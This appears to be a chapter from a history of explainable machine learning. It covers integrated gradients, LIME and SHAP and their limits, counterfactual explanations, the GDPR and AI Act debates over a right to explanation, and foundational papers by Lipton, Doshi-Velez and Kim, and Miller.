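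Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input *x*′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input *x*, averaging the slope along the way:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from the baseline to the input and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the score. The attributions always add up to the difference between the scores of the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. The method needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations for most networks, but because it needs gradients, it can't explain a random forest or a model whose owner releases only its outputs.

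Like the early heat maps, the method helped engineers find faults. In a network that screened molecules for drug research, it gave identical attributions to atoms with different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design. They also used it to find that a model that sorted questions by type had learned to treat "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to treat interchangeable features alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give new sets of axioms that do establish the method's uniqueness. But Shapley values are also the only solution to a reasonable set of axioms, and the two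 methods can disagree. For example, suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, which determines the output, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the choice between these answers is "somewhat subjective".

### Why LIME and SHAP spread

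By 2021 LIME and SHAP were two of the most popular ways to explain a model from outside, according to *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021). They work on any model, need no retraining and come as free software. The Ljubljana sampling method of 2010 also worked on any model without retraining, so LIME and SHAP probably owe much of their popularity to the software and to the growing number of people who had a black box to explain. The SHAP package draws charts of the results. A later addition, TreeExplainer, quickly calculates exact values for collections of decision trees, the kind of model that lenders had adopted.

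### Random copies and impossible people

Because LIME makes its copies at random, two runs on the same case can give different explanations, although Ribeiro and colleagues had described the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise". Zhou and colleagues ran it 100 times on one prediction of a breast cancer model, and only three features appeared in the top five every time. Explanations were much less stable for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 measurements. For two patients, they compared the top-five lists from 20 runs, measuring the overlap between two lists as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both. The average overlap was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for the other.

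Their remedy, S-LIME, runs a statistical test before LIME chooses each feature. If the leading feature's advantage over the runner-up could easily be due to chance, S-LIME makes more copies. This raised the overlap for the two patients to 1.0 and 0.78, with up to 100,000 copies instead of 1,000. *Green LIME* (2025) still describes instability as the most frequent criticism of LIME, and proposes selecting the copies by a planned design instead of at random. Both remedies make the explanation repeatable, but it can still misrepresent the model.

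Many of the copies describe people who could not exist, a harder problem that the Ljubljana method already had. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, in which the calculation can combine "never married" with "husband". No such person appears in the training data, so the model's score may be meaningless. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) points out that this also allows fraud, because a developer can produce the desired explanation by changing the model's behaviour only on impossible inputs, which leaves every real decision unchanged.

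*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) proposes training a second model to fill in missing features with values that fit the known ones, as in Lundberg and Lee's original definition. However, this can give credit to features the model doesn't use. Suppose a lender's model ignores an applicant's sex but uses an occupation that largely reveals it. The usual calculation gives sex an attribution of zero. The realistic one gives it a nonzero attribution, because knowing the applicant's sex changes the expected score. Zero is correct for someone asking which columns the model reads, but it hides the connection from someone looking for discrimination. *Threading the Needle* adds that the realistic version can also be manipulated. People may not prefer it either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated clearest a version that fills in every missing feature independently,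 which makes the problem of impossible inputs worse.

All these methods also compare the input with a reference, and the choice of reference affects the result. In integrated gradients, a pixel that matches the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, so with a black baseline, a dog's black fur can't count as evidence for "dog". A bank would likewise get different attributions for a refused applicant depending on whether it compared them with the average applicant or a typical successful one. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people always assign blame by imagining the cause absent, and they recommend a baseline that carries no signal and scores near zero. That works reasonably well for photographs, but it isn't obvious what income would carry no signal.

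### Explanations that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

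The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. One test used a network that predicted COMPAS risk labels from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, their feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where each word is a feature. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about super-pixels, with a correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and another gradient method had almost no correlation over individual pixels (0.001).

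In a further study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and chose which to rely on when the two conflicted. When Kernel SHAP was an option, they chose it 66.7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, which would include one that concealed a fault like the reliance on snow. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven settled them by personal rules of thumb, five had no way of settling them, and only two proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

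The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, since a gradient describes the effect of a small change and a SHAP value describes a comparison with the average. But the data scientists were using them all to find out which features mattered most. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training the model so that the methods agree more. Practitioners would then not have to choose between methods, though two methods can agree on a wrong answer.

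### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can be useless for some of the questions people use them to answer. Their theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. They show that a flexible enough class of models contains a model to match any combination of attribution and behaviour near the input, so a user cannot infer that behaviour from the attribution alone.

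For example, suppose a model's score depends only on income, an applicant earning £30,000 scores 0.42, and the average score is 0.60. Completeness then fixes income's attribution at −0.18, the difference between the two scores. The applicant wants to know whether earning slightly more would help, which depends on whether the score rises, falls or stays flat as income increases from £30,000. The attribution doesn't answer this, because all three are compatible with the same two scores.

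The theorem concerns the worst case, so the methods might still work better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. They checked whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the model's score, and if the model was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

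SHAP divides the difference between a score and the average among the features, and it does that correctly by definition. A defender can reply that it was never meant to answer these questions, but people read more into its results. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. They recommend deciding on the question first and then testing the model directly. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change to ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, shifts the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

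*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) later proved that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions when features are correlated, and proposed scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that with correlated features no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models (the Rashomon set) rank the same features in opposite orders. The feature that SHAP ranked first changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. A bank that retrains its model may therefore give a similar applicant a different main reason for refusal.

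### LIME and SHAP in 2025 and 2026

None of this has displaced LIME and SHAP. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, describe SHAP as one of the most commonly used methods that work on any model. Much of the recent research is about using it more carefully. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace the usual failures to each method's assumptions, such as its baseline and how it fills in missing features, and offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

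Financial supervisors take a similar view. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, lists inaccuracy, instability and misleading results among the limits of current techniques. It also describes guidance issued that year by the international association of insurance supervisors, under which an insurer could be allowed to use a complex model only if it also runs a tool such as Shapley values or LIME. Where the risks are high or the tools inadequate, the guidance suggests considering a simpler model, which is close to Rudin's position. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would accept some loss of explainability for better performance if the bank or insurer manages the risks.

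SHAP's charts are also hard for lay people to read. Dwiyanti and colleagues therefore send the charts and the underlying numbers to one of OpenAI's language models, which writes a plain-language explanation for about two cents. During development, the explanations sometimes mixed up the average prediction and the patient's prediction, so the researchers added definitions of both to the model's instructions. Users in a small healthcare study found the text easier to understand than the charts alone, but the study did not test whether they drew the right conclusions from it.

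## The European "right to explanation" and counterfactual explanations, 2016–2018

A bank that used LIME or SHAP to explain why it refused an application could still keep the explanation to itself. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Parliament adopted in April 2016 to govern how organisations use personal data, seemed to remove this choice. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, explained to machine learning researchers why the law mattered to them. Unlike the 1995 directive it replaced, which worked through separate national laws, the GDPR applies directly in every member state. It also covers foreign companies that handle EU residents' data, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

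Four parts of the GDPR matter for explanations:

| Provision | What it provides | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles 13 and 14 | An organisation that collects personal data must disclose any automated decision-making covered by Article 22, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences | Binding |
| Article 15 | A person can request the same information at any time | Binding |
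| Article 22 | People have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or they explicitly consent. Under a contract or consent, they can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision | Binding |
| Recital 71 | The safeguards should include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" | Not binding |

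The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in Recital 71. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that come before a law's articles and give the reasons for the law. Courts use them to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot create a rule of its own.

### A right to explanation, or only to be informed

Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the law would "effectively create" a right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision. They thought the explanation should at least relate the input features to the predictions. A loan applicant could then find out which features count most, or whether belonging to a minority lowers the chance of approval. Goodman and Flaxman doubted that anyone could explain the weights of a large neural network, but presented the problem as an opportunity for computer scientists.

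In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied that the GDPR created only a "right to be informed". They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision. For example, a credit agency can tell people in advance what kinds of data it uses and what lenders do with the scores, but it can explain how an applicant's data produced a score only after scoring that applicant. Articles 13 and 14 require notice around the time the organisation collects the data, usually before there is a decision to explain. A person can use Article 15 after a decision, but its wording is the same, so Wachter and colleagues concluded that it covers the same general information.

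The drafting history also supported their argument. The European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation in the article that became Article 22. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, suggested putting it in a recital instead, and the final text did so. This strongly suggests that the legislators did not want Article 22 itself to contain the right. It is weaker evidence about "meaningful information", which stayed in the binding text.

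Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, argued from the phrase "meaningful information" that a right to such information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. In their view, the information must be meaningful to the person concerned, who probably has no technical training. It should at least let that person exercise other rights, for instance by contesting the decision or judging whether they have a discrimination claim.

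Selbst and Powles also rejected the distinction between explaining the system and explaining the decision. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so a complete explanation of the model, together with the applicant's data, would also explain the decision. This is true of a short rule list, but not of the bank's neural network, whose weights mean nothing to an applicant. Neither side claimed that the law required a complete explanation, and a bank can easily describe its network in general terms without explaining a particular refusal.

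The EU's data protection authorities at first took the narrower view. In 2018 guidelines, they described Article 15 as covering the expected consequences of the processing "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) called the provisions a "strange mishmash of texts" that countries might interpret differently.

### The smallest change that would have won the loan

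Wachter and Mittelstadt thought explanations were worth giving even though the law did not require them. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), written with a computer scientist, proposes a kind that organisations could give voluntarily without revealing how their models work. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have changed the outcome. In the paper's example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is refused a loan and is told that they would have got it with an income of £45,000. This fits Miller's finding that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else.

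The calculation resembles training in reverse. The computer keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the applicant, looking for

arg min over *x*′, max over λ, of λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *x* is the real applicant, *x*′ is an altered version, *f* is the model and *y*′ is the desired score. The first term measures how far the altered applicant's score is from the desired one. The second measures how far the altered applicant is from the real one. The computer solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to the target.

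For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ.

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, the typical gap between a person's value and the median. Dividing by it puts pounds and years on a common scale and makes a change count for less if the feature varies a lot from person to person.

The bank's applicant has an income of £30,000, debts of £12,000 and a score of 0.42, and the threshold is 0.50. Suppose that each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.008 to the score and each £1,000 less debt adds 0.01. Suppose also that the median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debts. At least three altered applicants would then reach the threshold:

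| Income | Debts | Score | Distance from the real applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £40,000 | £12,000 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| £35,000 | £8,000 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| £30,000 | £4,000 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

The first is the closest, so the bank would tell the applicant that £10,000 more income would have been enough. The search approaches this answer as λ grows. With λ at 50, it leaves the income at £30,000, because any improvement in the score costs more in distance than it gains. With λ at 1,000 it proposes about £39,200, and with λ at 10,000 about £39,900. (In practice the bank would set the target slightly above the threshold.)

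Minimising this distance tends to change few features, which keeps the explanation short. If the bank squared each scaled difference before adding them up, the closest applicant would have an income of £38,000 and debts of £10,400, and the explanation would list two changes instead of one.

### What the search found about law students

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. Researchers on fairness often use these data because models trained on them are biased against black students. The question was what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. One black student had a grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 28.0 and a prediction well below average. The answer depended on how the search measured distance:

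| Distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Plain differences, divided by the median absolute deviation | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The first distance measure produced an impossible grade average, because grades cover a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a large change in grades counted as a small distance. The search also assigned the student a race of −0.3, on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The researchers fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, then keeping the closer result.

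With all three distances, the counterfactuals for both black students in the example changed their race, which shows that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not change their race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it reveals only some of the features on which the decision depended.

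Researchers already used almost the same search to fool image classifiers. They looked for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a network label it differently, and often found one too slight for people to see. Such a change is a correct counterfactual, but it explains nothing to a person. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought the method would not be reliable for photographs until researchers could better describe what makes an altered image realistic.

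### Grounds to contest, or advice to act on

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. A counterfactual helps someone contest a refusal by showing which data to check. If the bank tells an applicant that an income of £40,000 would have been enough, and the applicant earns £42,000, the bank has probably used the wrong figure. The GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate data, but an organisation may hold thousands of items about someone and need not tell them which ones affected the decision.

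An applicant who wants to reapply can learn from a counterfactual whether a pay rise would help, which a SHAP value does not show. Unlike a surrogate model, a counterfactual cannot give the wrong result, because the bank has run the altered application through the real model.

A counterfactual leaves nearly everything else about the model hidden. The applicant who is told that an income of £40,000 would have succeeded does not learn how much debts matter or how the network treats other people. They cannot even be sure that £50,000 would also succeed, because the network's score may not keep rising with income. A single counterfactual would therefore not meet the minimum that Goodman and Flaxman set. Wachter and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, because the bank can protect its trade secrets and other customers' data. But they acknowledge that counterfactuals cannot provide the statistical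 evidence needed to assess a system for racial bias, and that more general explanations are still necessary.

One objection is that a decision usually has many counterfactuals. The applicant might find it much easier to pay off £8,000 of debt than to earn £10,000 more, but the formula scores the pay rise as the smaller change because incomes vary more across the bank's customers. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, found by starting the search from different random points. DiCE, a method from 2020, also gives a higher score to sets of counterfactuals that differ more from one another. But each additional counterfactual reveals more about the model, and Wachter and colleagues assume there will be a reasonable limit on the number. If the bank chooses which counterfactuals to show, it can leave out any that would embarrass it.

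The suggested change may also be impossible, as it was for the black law students. The bank could prevent this by keeping the search from changing race, age or anything else the applicant cannot change. The advice would be more useful, but the applicant would lose the evidence of discrimination they would most need to contest the decision. One explanation cannot always serve both purposes, so the bank would have to run the search twice, once with those features fixed and once without.

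Even a change the applicant can make may alter other features. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job, the three years in the current job become zero, and the score may stay below 0.50. The method doesn't account for this because it treats features as independent of one another. Wachter and colleagues defend this assumption as sensible for finding errors in the data, and argue that a realistic causal model would be very hard to build and explain, but the assumption is weaker for giving advice. The bank may also have replaced its model by the time the applicant returns. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise the loan by contract to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period.

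### The judgment of 2025

British guidance moved towards explaining individual decisions before the courts settled the legal question. In 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, read the GDPR as requiring only general information about the effects of profiling. In 2020 it published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The guidance distinguishes six types of explanation, which cover the reasons for a decision, who is responsible, what data the organisation used, and the system's fairness, safety and impact.

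The EU's Court of Justice first addressed the scope of Article 22 in the SCHUFA case of 2023. The article had seemed easy to avoid, because even slight human involvement might keep a decision from being "solely" automated. The court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox describes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

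The court addressed explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and another Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

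The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. It reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that the main purpose of the information is to let people give their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. The court used Recital 71 to support its interpretation of the binding article, a role for recitals that both sides in the 2017 dispute had accepted.

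The ruling requires the agency to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, but not to reveal the model's full inner workings. The court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement. It added that it could be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, a court or regulator can examine it in private, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

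### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU added a second right in Article 86 of its 2024 *AI Act*. When an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to help make a decision about a person, that person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated, such as a loan officer's decision to refuse an application on the basis of a model's score.

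The right applies to most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit assessment, but its starting date is less clear. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Provisions that the amendment did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, appears to have been in effect since then. But section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, a bank could argue that its credit model is not yet legally a high-risk system and that Article 86 does not cover it.

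## Three papers that asked what an explanation is, 2016–2019

The GDPR gave companies a reason to explain their decisions, but machine learning researchers had not agreed on what an explanation was. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) pointed out that nobody knew what form the new legal explanations would take, or how to prove that one was correct and not just reassuring. Papers regularly called models "interpretable" without defining the word. After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded that the word had no settled meaning, not even an unwritten one, which made these claims "quasi-scientific".

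### Five reasons for wanting interpretability

Lipton began with what people hoped to gain. The usual score for a classifier needs only its predictions and the right answers, so anyone who also asks for an interpretation must care about something the score leaves out. A company that uses a model to hire staff, for example, wants its decisions to be legal and ethical as well as profitable, and it can't easily turn ethics into a number to optimise. Lipton found five motives in the literature:

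- **Trust.** If this only means confidence that a model is accurate, a test score is enough. It can also mean willingness to hand over control, which depends on where the model fails. If it fails only on cases that people also get wrong, handing over control costs nothing.
- **Causality.** Researchers hope that the associations in a model, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, will suggest causes they can test by experiment.
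- **Transferability.** A model can fail when conditions change, as the pneumonia model would have done if hospitals had stopped giving patients with asthma extra care. People can also game a model. Borrowers can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits, which makes them no more able to repay.
- **Informativeness.** A doctoral student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper learns little from the name of a conference alone.
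- **Fairness.** People want to check that decisions are ethical and to contest them. Lipton thought that an explanation would help with this only if it made claims that the person could show to be false.

A model may satisfy some of these motives but not others. A short rule list shows an applicant exactly why the bank refused the loan, but its rules may reflect correlations that would mislead a scientist looking for causes.

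### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton then divided the available techniques into two groups. Transparency means understanding how a model works, and it comes in three forms:

| Form | What a person understands | A model that lacks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulatability | The whole model, well enough to work through every step of a prediction in a reasonable time | A list of 4,000 rules |
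| Decomposability | Each input, parameter and calculation separately | A linear model whose inputs are obscure combinations of measurements |
| Algorithmic transparency | The training procedure, for instance through a proof that it always reaches a single solution | A deep neural network |

A large decision tree can be partly simulatable, because a person may be able to follow one case through it without keeping the whole tree in mind.

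The other group, post-hoc explanation, includes written explanations, visualisations, local explanations and comparisons with similar cases. Lipton observes that people offer only this kind, since nobody can inspect the workings of their brains, and that they may explain a decision through a different process from the one they used to reach it. Lipton likewise describes a system in which one model chose the moves in a game and another learned to produce explanations like those of human players, so the explanations could sound right without describing how the first model chose its moves. Lipton also cites reports that admissions officers have used words such as "leadership" and "originality" to disguise racial or gender discrimination, and warns that developers who optimise explanations to please people may produce similarly misleading ones.

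### Are linear models easier to understand?

Many papers recommended linear models over deep networks on the grounds that linear models were interpretable. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) had already questioned this for large models, and Lipton argued that whether it is true depends on the form of transparency. Linear models have more algorithmic transparency, but nobody can work through the calculations of one with thousands of weights, and a compact neural network might be easier to follow.

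Linear models can also lose decomposability, because to perform as well as a deep network, which can start from the raw measurements, they often need features that specialists have heavily processed. Even a weight on a familiar feature can mislead. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

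This refutes the general claim, but the comparison is generous to deep networks. Lipton's definition of decomposability covers parameters and calculations as well as inputs, and a network with familiar inputs still has many weights that mean nothing to anyone. On small problems, such as the FICO challenge with its 23 features, a linear or additive model remains much easier to follow. It is harder to dispute Lipton's advice that researchers say which kind of interpretability they mean and, for a post-hoc method, state its purpose and give evidence that it achieves it.

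### When a problem is incompletely specified

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". This is close to circular, and they admitted that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". They wrote more about when people need explanations and how to test them.

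Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that some systems, such as those that sort letters by postcode, do not need explanations. People could do without them if mistakes did little harm, or if researchers had studied the problem and tested the system well enough for people to trust it. In other cases, they thought the need for explanations came from "incompleteness" in how people had specified the problem.

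Incompleteness differs from uncertainty because its extent cannot be calculated. Engineers may be uncertain where a missile is, but they can calculate how uncertain they are. A lender who wants a fair model cannot list every form of unfairness or calculate how much the list leaves out. Similarly, a medical system might choose the best treatment for lowering cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking it. An explanation gives people a chance to notice what the specification omitted. The pneumonia project fits this account well, because its models predicted who would die under existing care, while the hospitals wanted to know who would be in danger without it.

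It is difficult to know when a problem is understood well enough that explanations aren't needed. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave aircraft collision avoidance as an example of such a problem, but Schetinin's team had built readable decision trees for a similar task, warning when aircraft were too close together. Researchers had also used the PASCAL photographs for years before anyone noticed the copyright tag on the horse pictures.

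### Three levels of evaluation

According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, most researchers judged interpretability by the standard of "you'll know it when you see it". Some showed that a system was useful and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a type of model interpretable, such as rule lists, and then looked for the best model of that type. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation instead:

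| Level | Participants and task | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application-grounded | Experts, real task | Doctors diagnose patients with the system's explanations, and researchers compare the results with those of doctors who get explanations from other people |
| Human-grounded | Lay people, simplified task | Participants see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output |
| Functionally grounded | No people, proxy measure | Researchers show that a new method produces sparser models than its rivals |

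The least expensive tests use a proxy such as sparsity, which Doshi-Velez and Kim accept mainly where experiments have already shown that it helps people. The credit-scoring researchers of 2007 had called extracted rules comprehensible without running such experiments. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) cites an experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, the developers of LIME, as a good example of the human-grounded level, but describes the literature on evaluation measures as scarce.

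Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table that could help researchers find out when a cheap test predicts the result of an expensive one. Its rows would be real tasks and its columns explanation methods. One cell might record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Statistical analysis of the table could then reveal what makes a method suit a task, such as how much time the user has or how many separate ideas the explanation contains. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that filling the table would be expensive, because every cell requires its own experiment.

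A test with people can also measure the wrong thing. In one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded tests, participants pick the better of two explanations, which rewards a plausible explanation even if it misrepresents the model. Having participants predict the model's output is a stricter test, because a convincing but false explanation should lead to wrong predictions.

### How people explain things to each other

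Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, thought XAI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017, published in a journal in 2019), he surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He defined interpretability as how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and treated explanation as one way to reach that understanding. He drew four main findings from the survey.

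People's explanations are *contrastive*. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of some other event, which philosophers call the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

An applicant who asks "Why did the bank refuse me?" might want to know why it refused them instead of accepting them, why it refused them but accepted a colleague, or why it refused them now but accepted them last year. Each question needs a different answer. A SHAP value compares the applicant with the average, and a counterfactual explanation compares them with the most similar applicant who would have succeeded. Neither method takes account of which comparison the applicant had in mind.

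*Semantics and explanation* (2020) holds that counterfactual explanations embody Miller's principles. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, warn against treating "contrastive" and "counterfactual" as synonyms. If an applicant asks why a bank refused them a loan but gave one to a colleague, the bank could answer this contrastive question with a fact, such as that the colleague has no debts, whereas a counterfactual always describes something that did not happen.

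Explanations are also *selective*. People pick one or two causes from a long chain and tend to prefer causes that are unusual, recent or under somebody's control. Miller therefore argues that displaying a whole causal chain is not in itself an explanation, because most lay users could not interpret it.

Miller's third finding is that *causes matter more than probabilities*. A doctor who hears that patients with asthma died less often will not be satisfied until she learns the cause, which was that these patients received intensive care.

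Finally, explanations are *social*. The explainer considers what the listener already knows, and the listener can ask for more. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of insects and spiders. A user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", and the program answers that the animal has eight legs. The user asks how it knows, and it highlights the legs on the picture. When the user objects that an octopus has eight legs too, the program replies that it can only classify arthropods. Users could ask MYCIN such follow-up questions with WHY and HOW, but they cannot ask them of a heat map.

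### Seventeen papers from a reading list

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, checked how much XAI research drew on such findings. They took the 23 papers on the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, excluded one that was a survey of cognitive science, and judged 17 of the rest to be on topic. Their table shows that five of the 17 (four, according to their text) cited relevant research on how people explain things, and that only one of these described a method based on it. Testing on people was applicable to 14 of the papers, but only four reported it. One of those four was the paper on the army training game, whose evaluation did not mention the explanations.

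Miller and colleagues call their survey "merely illustrative". They did not pick the papers to suit their argument, because other researchers had suggested them, but a workshop reading list is not a random sample. Citations are also an imperfect measure, since LIME scored zero for social science even though Miller and colleagues praised its developers for learning from their own experiments with people.

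The subtitle of their paper, "Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum", comes from a book by Alan Cooper about programmers who design software for themselves. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) replies that engineers and domain experts demand the most from the information behind an explanation.

### Should software explain as people do?

People's preferences are a risky guide to good explanations. Miller and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people disproportionately favoured simple explanations over more likely ones. Miller suggests that a convincing explanation may sometimes be better than a more likely one when the aim is to win trust. This is very close to what Lipton warned about. A bank that followed the suggestion could tell an applicant about their debts and leave out a less comfortable cause of its decision.

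The evidence on contrastive explanations is also mixed. Miller cites research by Lim and Dey showing that users often ask "Why not?". But in a 2009 experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, answers to "Why not?" helped people less than answers to "Why?". Some philosophers also deny that every question has a foil. In their view, people who ask out of curiosity want the full chain of causes, and an engineer looking for a fault probably does too.

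Miller's preference for causes over statistics is harder to apply to a trained model. The pneumonia data contained nothing about why patients with asthma survived. The network gave them a low risk score because of the statistical link between asthma and survival, so a program that mentioned intensive care would not have been explaining the network. Rudin makes the same distinction, and uses "explanation" for an account of how a model works, not of how the world works.

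### Krishnan's case against interpretability

The philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) doubted that the field needed interpretability at all. People want it to achieve other goals, such as avoiding discrimination, and there may be better ways to reach them. Making interpretability the goal mistakes one possible solution for the problem. Krishnan also argued that the causes of an output may not justify it. In *Against Interpretability*, a summary of Krishnan's paper, Pedeferri (2021) writes that a person asked for the reasons behind an answer would not describe their neurons firing.

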